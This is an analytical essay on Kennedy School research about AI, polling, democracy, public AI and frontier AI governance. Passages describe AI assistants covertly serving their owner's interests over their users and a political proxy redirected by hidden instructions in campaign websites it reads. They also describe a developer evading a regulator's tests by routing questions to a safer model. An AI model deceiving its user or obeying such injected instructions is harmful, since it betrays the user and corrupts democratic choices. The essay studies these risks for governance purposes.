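In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (2023), Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier tested whether ChatGPT could predict how Americans would answer a survey.

They asked the chatbot to respond as a particular kind of person, for example a politically liberal, non-white man aged 30 or younger. It had to give that person's position as a number on the survey's scale, then write a short letter to the editor as that person. The team varied ideology (five groups), age (four), gender (two) and race (two), which makes 80 combinations. They collected 100 answers for each combination on each of seven questions, 56,000 in total, for about $18. They estimated that a human survey of that size would cost at least a thousand times as much.

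The comparison was the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an annual online survey of about 60,000 Americans. The team picked questions on which age, gender or race mattered relatively much and ideology relatively little, to make the test harder. These are the results by ideological group for six of the questions:

| Question | Correlation with human answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all abortions | 98% | 6% |
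| Approve of the Supreme Court | 97% | About 10% or less |
| Feel safe around the police | 93% | 38% |
| Stricter checks on gun buyers under 21 | 91% | 29% |
| Produce more fossil fuels | 86% | 23% |
| Let states import prescription drugs | 67% | 31% |

A high correlation means that the chatbot's answers rose and fell across the groups as people's answers did, but the levels may still be wrong. For instance, ChatGPT's answers correctly showed that conservatives feel safer around the police than liberals do, but exaggerated how unsafe liberals feel. The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because they compare only five groups. Any set of answers that changes steadily from left to right will correlate highly with real opinion if real opinion does the same.

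ChatGPT was less accurate on other demographic differences. Its answers did not reflect that older people feel safer around the police or that younger people are more opposed to producing fossil fuels. They also greatly overstated the gap between men and women on banning abortion, presumably because a large gap seems plausible.

The method failed on the seventh question, which was about American involvement in the war in Ukraine, the kind of new issue that campaigns most want to poll. The model's training data ended in September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion. ChatGPT predicted that very liberal people would oppose involvement, but real respondents supported it almost uniformly. The prediction seems to have been based on the left's opposition to the Iraq war.

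GPT-3.5, the model in the experiment, is now obsolete, but later research found some of the same problems. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's average answers came close to those in another large American survey, but varied too little from person to person and changed with small differences in wording. Joon Sung Park and colleagues had more success that year after interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and giving a model the transcripts. On a standard social survey, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later. It was also less biased between racial and ideological groups than a model given only demographic descriptions, which were all that Sanders and colleagues gave ChatGPT.

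### Whom does the AI work for?

Schneier's *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, from late 2023, describes how AI might teach voters about issues, summarise letters to legislators, moderate debates, draft laws, advise campaigns, do legal work, generate arguments, enforce laws, spread propaganda and vote on people's behalf. He was most interested in cases where doing a job faster or more cheaply changes the institution around it. Courts, for example, rely on lawsuits taking effort to file. If AI makes it easy to file thousands, a court could raise its fees, which would hurt the poor, or use its own AI to process them, but Schneier didn't much like either idea.

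In a September 2023 lecture at the Kennedy School, *AI and Trust*, Schneier argued that an AI acting on one person's behalf may secretly serve someone else. He first distinguished trust in a friend, which comes from knowing the friend's character, from trust in an airline, which comes from the laws, inspections and technology that make it reliable. Companies profit when customers confuse the two and treat a business as a friend.

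Schneier expected AI to make this confusion worse, because it talks like a person, and an AI personal assistant would know almost everything about its user. But the assistant would belong to a company that exists to make money. He calls such a system a double agent. It might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid for the recommendation, or explain a political issue in the way that suits its owner.

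Schneier's argument assumes that an owner's interests shape what a model does for its user. His evidence came from older services, such as search engines and shops that show paid results first. The comparison is reasonable, but companies funded by subscriptions have more reason to please their users than companies funded by advertising. Schneier would answer that users don't know how a company trained its model or what hidden instructions the model follows, so they can't tell which assistants are loyal and reward the companies that make them.

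Schneier therefore wanted governments to require openness about training and bias, and to give AI companies legal duties of loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. He thought the European Union was wrong to regulate AI systems instead of the people behind them. This distinction is less sharp than he made it, since the EU's AI Act places its duties on the companies that supply and use those systems.

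His other proposal was public AI, a model that the public builds and controls politically, and that anyone can use or build on. His definition excludes companies' free chatbots, models that governments license from companies, and even open-source models that anyone may change. On Harvard Kennedy School's podcast that month, he said that an AI representing him in politics must not be "in the pocket of its corporate masters".

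The best working example came from Switzerland, where two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built a language model called Apertus and published its code, training data and the finished model. In *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (2025), Sanders and Schneier used it to answer the objection about cost, because the Swiss had spent far less than the trillions of dollars people associate with AI. They put its performance about a year behind that of the big companies' models.

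By June 2026 they had conceded in the Guardian that Apertus "doesn't seriously compete" with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they argue that it doesn't have to. They compare public AI to a public health insurance plan, which sets a minimum that private insurers must beat. A public model could do the same for openness, price and respect for copyright. This works only if enough people would switch to a weaker model for those reasons, and most consumers may not. Government offices are a more promising market, because a legislature can require them to use an open model for decisions about citizens.

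State control is a harder problem. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders admit that a public model could serve one nation's interests or help a government oppress its own citizens. They reply that voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and that private models would still exist as an alternative. But a governing party could tilt a public model's political answers long before the next election, so the model would also need the kind of independence that some countries give their broadcasters or central banks.

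### *Rewiring Democracy*

Schneier and Sanders brought these ideas together in a book, *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), which argues that AI increases the power of whoever uses it. In an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, Sanders illustrated this with two cases of AI in lawmaking. A city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a bill on water infrastructure, and it became the first law known to have been written by AI. In the United Arab Emirates, the ruler of Dubai promised to use AI for a "comprehensive legislative plan" covering local and federal law. AI gave the councillor some of the drafting help that usually comes from lobbyists and gave the ruler a faster way to dictate rules, but the same software would not let an ordinary citizen make law.

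Brazil's courts have used AI since at least 2019 to distribute cases, research the law, transcribe hearings, spot duplicate filings and draft initial orders for signature. In 2025 the supreme court's backlog fell to its lowest level in 33 years. But lawyers use AI too, and new cases have risen by nearly 40% in five years, much as Schneier predicted in 2023. Sanders and Schneier don't think this is necessarily bad, because suing the government is a way for citizens to take part in politics. The figures don't show how much of either change AI caused, or whether the rulings got better.

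The book offers a four-part plan to resist harmful uses of AI, adopt responsible ones, reform the industry and repair democracy. Schneier told Jacobsen that repairing democracy felt most urgent. The industry reforms include public AI, and regulation that targets what companies and users do instead of technical details such as a model's size. Schneier and Sanders also list seven principles for democratic AI, including that it be widely available, transparent and "actively debiased".

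Schneier and Sanders's most radical idea is an AI that acts as a citizen's political proxy. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt published by AI Frontiers, describes an assistant that learns its owner's views from past votes and conversations. It could start by advising its owner how to vote. Later it might vote by itself whenever it could confidently predict the owner's view, and ask when it couldn't. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, and millions of proxies might one day debate and pass laws together. Schneier and Sanders call this speculative, but they think it could give more influence to people who rarely vote.

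The proxy would have to detect when its answers are unreliable. ChatGPT failed to do this in their polling experiment, confidently giving wrong answers about Ukraine. Interviews like Park's would help, but people's views on a new issue may not follow from anything they have said before. Security is another obstacle. Schneier told Jacobsen that nobody knows how to protect current AI from hidden instructions in the text it reads. A proxy that reads campaign websites would be an obvious target, and a single hidden instruction could change many votes.

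Schneier and Sanders also worry that citizens would lose the habit of democracy, because people form their opinions by discussing and arguing. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who reviewed the book for Nature, sees this as a reason to reject its whole approach. In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, Eubanks (2025) objects to the premise that democracy is an information system that turns individual preferences into policy. She argues that people's preferences form and change through politics itself, and that better information will not remove real conflicts of interest. She also points out that the book leaves preventing tyranny and protecting minorities off its list of democracy's purposes.

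Her criticism applies most strongly to proxies that vote without asking, since they skip the part of politics in which people change their minds. It applies less to a tool that transcribes court hearings, which can be useful whatever democracy is for. Robert Diab makes a related point in his review of *Rewiring Democracy*. Lawmakers often leave a clause vague on purpose because they can't agree and would rather let the courts decide. An AI that made every law clear could therefore make some compromises impossible.

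Another reviewer, in *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), complained that Schneier and Sanders list AI products without checking how well they work, and that they never explain what they mean by "actively" debiased. The Brazilian figures support the first complaint, since a shorter backlog shows that cases are being processed faster but not whether they are decided fairly.

### Should the public own the AI companies?

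In 2026 the debate moved from building public models to owning private companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that this would give the government voting shares and board seats. The profits would go to the public through a national investment fund.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders shared Senator Bernie Sanders's goals but disagreed with his method. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), published in the Guardian in June 2026, they warned that a government that owns half of a company wants its share price to rise, so it would be tempted to weaken regulation, hold back competitors and promote AI where it isn't appropriate. They cited Norway's national fund, whose large holdings in oil companies don't seem to have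 made those companies greener. They preferred to raise money through taxes, such as one on data centres' energy use, and to influence the technology through a public model.

Supporters of public stakes see more benefits. The LPE Project, a group of legal scholars who study political economy, put the value of the senator's 50% at about $7 trillion and argued that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing its influence. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argued that critics overlooked the civic benefits. Half the votes would give a government more control than an ordinary investor has, but this doesn't answer Schneier's point about what the government would want to do with that control. His own remedy has a milder form of the same problem, because a government that depends on taxing data centres also gains when AI companies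 build more of them.

Schneier and Sanders suspected that AI billionaires were open to public stakes because they expected favourable policies in return. By July, OpenAI had offered to contribute about 5% of its equity to a public fund, while Anthropic favoured taxes, according to GeekWire (2026).

In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went much further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing that the government take over both companies if investors decide they can't make money. Researchers would work in something like the national laboratories, and public utilities would run the data centres. This fits their objection to the senator's plan, since full ownership would leave no private shareholders to please. It fits less well with their case for public AI, in which private models protect citizens from a state monopoly. That protection would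 be much weaker if the government owned two of the leading developers. Their main safeguard is oversight by Congress, which their book described as too gridlocked to pass any meaningful law on AI.

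## Fellows and faculty on governing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, prepared for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defined it as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the best then available. In practice this mainly meant the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It excluded powerful but specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The models that meet the definition change as the technology improves, so a law that used it would need a way to update which models it covers.

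Researchers at the Kennedy School turned to frontier AI models mainly in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Kissinger and Allison's arms control proposal that October was an early example. The Belfer Center's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* briefly surveyed one danger, that AI could help people make biological weapons, and the questions that needed more analysis. It cited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had warned a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. That period is now over, but his forecast is hard to check because it was about how many people could mount an attack, and most people with that ability would never use it.

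### Danielle Allen's roadmap

The broadest proposal came from the Ash Center, where the political philosopher Danielle Allen directs a research group on renewing democracy. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) argued that governments were treating AI too narrowly, as a source of harms to be classified and punished. They wanted governments to decide what AI should be for, rather than govern in a way that is merely "reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending."

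One of their reasons is that the usual risk frameworks overlook some harms. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by level of risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. Allen and colleagues trace this approach to the rules for medical and behavioural research on human subjects, which have historically focused on harm to individuals. That focus makes harms to a whole society easy to miss. A safety inspector at a coal mine, for example, would have seen the injuries to miners, but not the warming of the climate or the security that coal made possible for billions of people.

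They also separate the risks of what a system can do from the risks of how it interacts with its surroundings. Suppose a court uses software to help set bail. If the developers trained it on racially biased decisions, it will reproduce the bias, which is a "capabilities risk". If judges then hand over more and more decisions to it, the public may lose confidence in the courts, which is an "interaction risk". Better training data could reduce the bias, but it might also encourage judges to defer to the software more.

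The positive part of the roadmap is based on power-sharing liberalism, a theory from Allen's 2023 book *Justice by Means of Democracy*. Liberals generally want government to protect private freedoms, such as speech and religion. Allen gives equal weight to the freedom to take part in governing, and she does not think prosperity can make up for its loss. She therefore argues that a just society needs political equality, institutions that include everyone, and enough material security for people to use both. Even a harmless AI industry would fall short of this standard if a few executives and investors decided what to build.

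Allen and colleagues give governments six tasks. Three are defensive: reducing the harm from making and using AI, blocking bad actors, and spotting new abilities in AI systems early enough for people to stay in control of them. The other three call for "large investments in public goods, personnel, and democracy itself". Governments would look for useful applications and steer development toward public goods, plan for the skilled people they need, and strengthen citizens' ability to direct the technology. Various public institutions would take responsibility for the different harms and opportunities. Schneier's public AI would fit easily into this programme.

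One objection is that such a broad programme has no specific rule for the most urgent risks. An official who learns that a new model can help design a pathogen needs to know who may stop its release, on what evidence and with what penalty. The goal of "blocking bad actors" doesn't specify any of these.

In the roadmap, Allen and colleagues call the dispute over whether to focus on present harms, such as bias, or on possible threats to human existence a "false dichotomy". They think governments can resolve it by having different bodies work on different risks at once. This is a good answer to people who fear that one subject will crowd out the other. It is less helpful to the official dealing with a dangerous model, because creating an office does not settle what the office may forbid. The bodies would also reopen the dispute every year when they compete for funding.

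Long-term public investment also depends on political support. Allen and colleagues used President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as one of their main American examples, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a year after they published.

### What governments would need to be able to do

Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, asked which tools governments lack. Her paper with Bucknall and colleagues, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), catalogued the technical work that would help people govern AI. A journal version followed in 2025.

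Technical AI governance differs from AI safety research, which tries to make the systems themselves safer. A researcher in this field might instead build a test that tells a regulator whether a system is safe. Reuel and colleagues describe six capacities that governance requires:

| Capacity | What it involves | One unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Finding harmful material in enormous training datasets |
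| Access | Letting outsiders study systems and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Giving researchers access to records of how people use a system |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system | Confirming which data a developer used for training |
| Security | Protecting systems from theft, misuse and tampering | Preventing the theft of a model |
| Operationalisation | Turning laws and principles into technical requirements | Correcting a system after its release |
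| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its effects are changing | Mapping the AI supply chain |

The other half of the taxonomy lists what people might govern: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and the deployment of finished systems. Assessment, access, verification and security apply to each of the four separately, giving 16 combinations. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring span the four as a whole.

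Some of the problems show how a sensible rule can fail for technical reasons. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the technical limits but could still do complex AI work, and it was a top seller in China until officials tightened the rules a year later. Writing a better rule requires knowing which properties of a chip matter most for AI. Removing harmful images from a public dataset can also backfire. The LAION-5B dataset contains the web addresses of images, so if its maintainers delete the bad entries, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the harmful images.

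Verification is difficult because a developer may have good reasons for secrecy. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its model refuses all requests for help with nerve agents. The company won't hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who stole them could run the model. Testing the model through the company's website isn't enough, since the company could secretly send the regulator's questions to a more cautious model.

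Cryptographers have a possible solution. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. Nobody can work back from the code to the weights, and the company cannot later find different weights that match it. The regulator then picks test questions at random, and the company returns each answer with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that the answer came from running the committed weights on that question. The regulator can check the certificate without learning anything about the weights.

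The number of questions matters as much as the cryptography. If the model helps with 1% of such requests, the chance that it refuses all 50 in a random sample is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰), so a test that small would probably miss the problem. With 500 questions, the chance falls to about 0.7%.

Even then, the regulator knows only what the committed model did. A customer might get a different model the following month unless the company keeps supplying proofs or allows spot checks. Producing such proofs for a large model takes far more computing than producing the answers. The regulator may also have asked the wrong questions. Reuel and colleagues describe the assessment of general-purpose models as still "more an art than a science".

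They acknowledge that many of the tools in their catalogue are speculative, and they do not claim that anyone can build them. They also acknowledge that some could do harm. Chips that report on their users, for example, might reveal a dangerous training run but might also let a government spy on ordinary customers. Some goals also conflict, since giving many outsiders access to a model makes it harder to protect. Comiter faced the same conflict in 2019 when he tried to reconcile security with outside checks for bias. Choosing between such goals is a political question, and the Allen roadmap is stronger on those.

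### What rivals could study together

Kissinger and Allison had left open how one country could check that another was keeping an AI agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examined whether rivals could at least do some of the necessary research together. Reuel was one of its 22 authors.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which Carter later took as a model for AI. Both sides gained from preventing an accidental explosion, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American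 papers on AI safety.

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which joint research could go wrong:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, is a safety technique that also improves performance.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could reveal other secrets, as when researchers who want to estimate how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure have to describe that infrastructure.
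- It could give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and conclude that cooperation is less challenging on verification and protocols.

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification favourably because it confirms or refutes something that one side has already claimed. A method for checking how much computing power a training run used, for instance, probably won't help anyone build a better model. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a country that helped design the checking tool could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory, but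 only with certified cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution.

Protocols are written rules and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights. Drafting them mostly means recording what both sides already know, so neither side reveals much. Countries can still push for standards that favour their own companies.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use the same computers for safety experiments and building harmful systems. Evaluations can require knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and no government wants to share that knowledge with a rival. Britain and the United States have run joint evaluations, but they are allies. Bucknall and colleagues do not tell governments to avoid either area.

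These expert judgements are not based on scores or measurements, and they cover only the risks. Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits of each kind of research for later work. This omission matters most for protocols, which may be safe partly because they add little to what each side knows. Verification research looks more valuable, since any serious agreement between rivals would depend on it.

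The Kennedy School can claim only a small share of the credit for these two papers. Reuel was the only author on the paper about rivals to list the Belfer Center, and she also listed Stanford. The two lead authors came from Oxford and the Safe AI Forum. None of the open-problems paper's 33 authors listed Harvard, and Reuel, who co-led the work, listed only Stanford. By contrast, Allen's group at the Ash Center produced the roadmap.

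### Do companies act on outsiders' warnings?

The school has a stronger claim to the work that followed in 2026, because Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the open-problems paper, joined the faculty as an assistant professor of public policy. According to his Harvard Kennedy School profile, he earned his doctorate at MIT and did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He also says he has never worked for a big technology company and never will.

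Casper and Reuel now lead a Belfer lab on technical AI governance. The Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* describes one of the lab's projects, the AI Observatory, which studies how people use AI through 85,633 conversational turns from seven datasets that users had agreed to share. The lab found that AI companies' own usage reports lean towards work-related use. Anthropic's method would have filtered out 48% of the Observatory's conversations. The Observatory is a useful check on the companies' reports, though people who agree to share their chats may differ from those who don't.

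In the autumn the lab published a "pre-mortem" on the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible, with nine predictions and two scenarios. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, a Harvard Gazette interview by Pazzanese (2026), Casper explained that an attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that also appear in some laws on frontier AI. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a company's closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction is weaker than it sounds because it rules out only a closed model with good safeguards, and few people would call the safeguards good after an attack.

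Casper and three co-authors collected more systematic evidence on whether AI companies act when outside testers find a danger. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, draws on 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, taken from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

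Most of these findings did not require a company to fix anything. The team kept 211 that reported a bad result for an identifiable model or developer and could be a credible safety hazard under the companies' published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk. The team then searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

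For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the team found no such response. That leaves 25 dangers that a company visibly addressed.

A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the testers, counts as not having responded, so the 86% is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a new safeguard in detail can help people get around it. But the public can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so the Belfer Center team concludes only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers respond consistently. The Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative found a similar lack of evidence at social media companies three years earlier.

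Casper and his co-authors compared outside AI testers with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for giving testers access, requiring companies to respond, and checking that fixes worked. Governments have so far done little to establish these procedures. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, and only one of those cases involved binding action.
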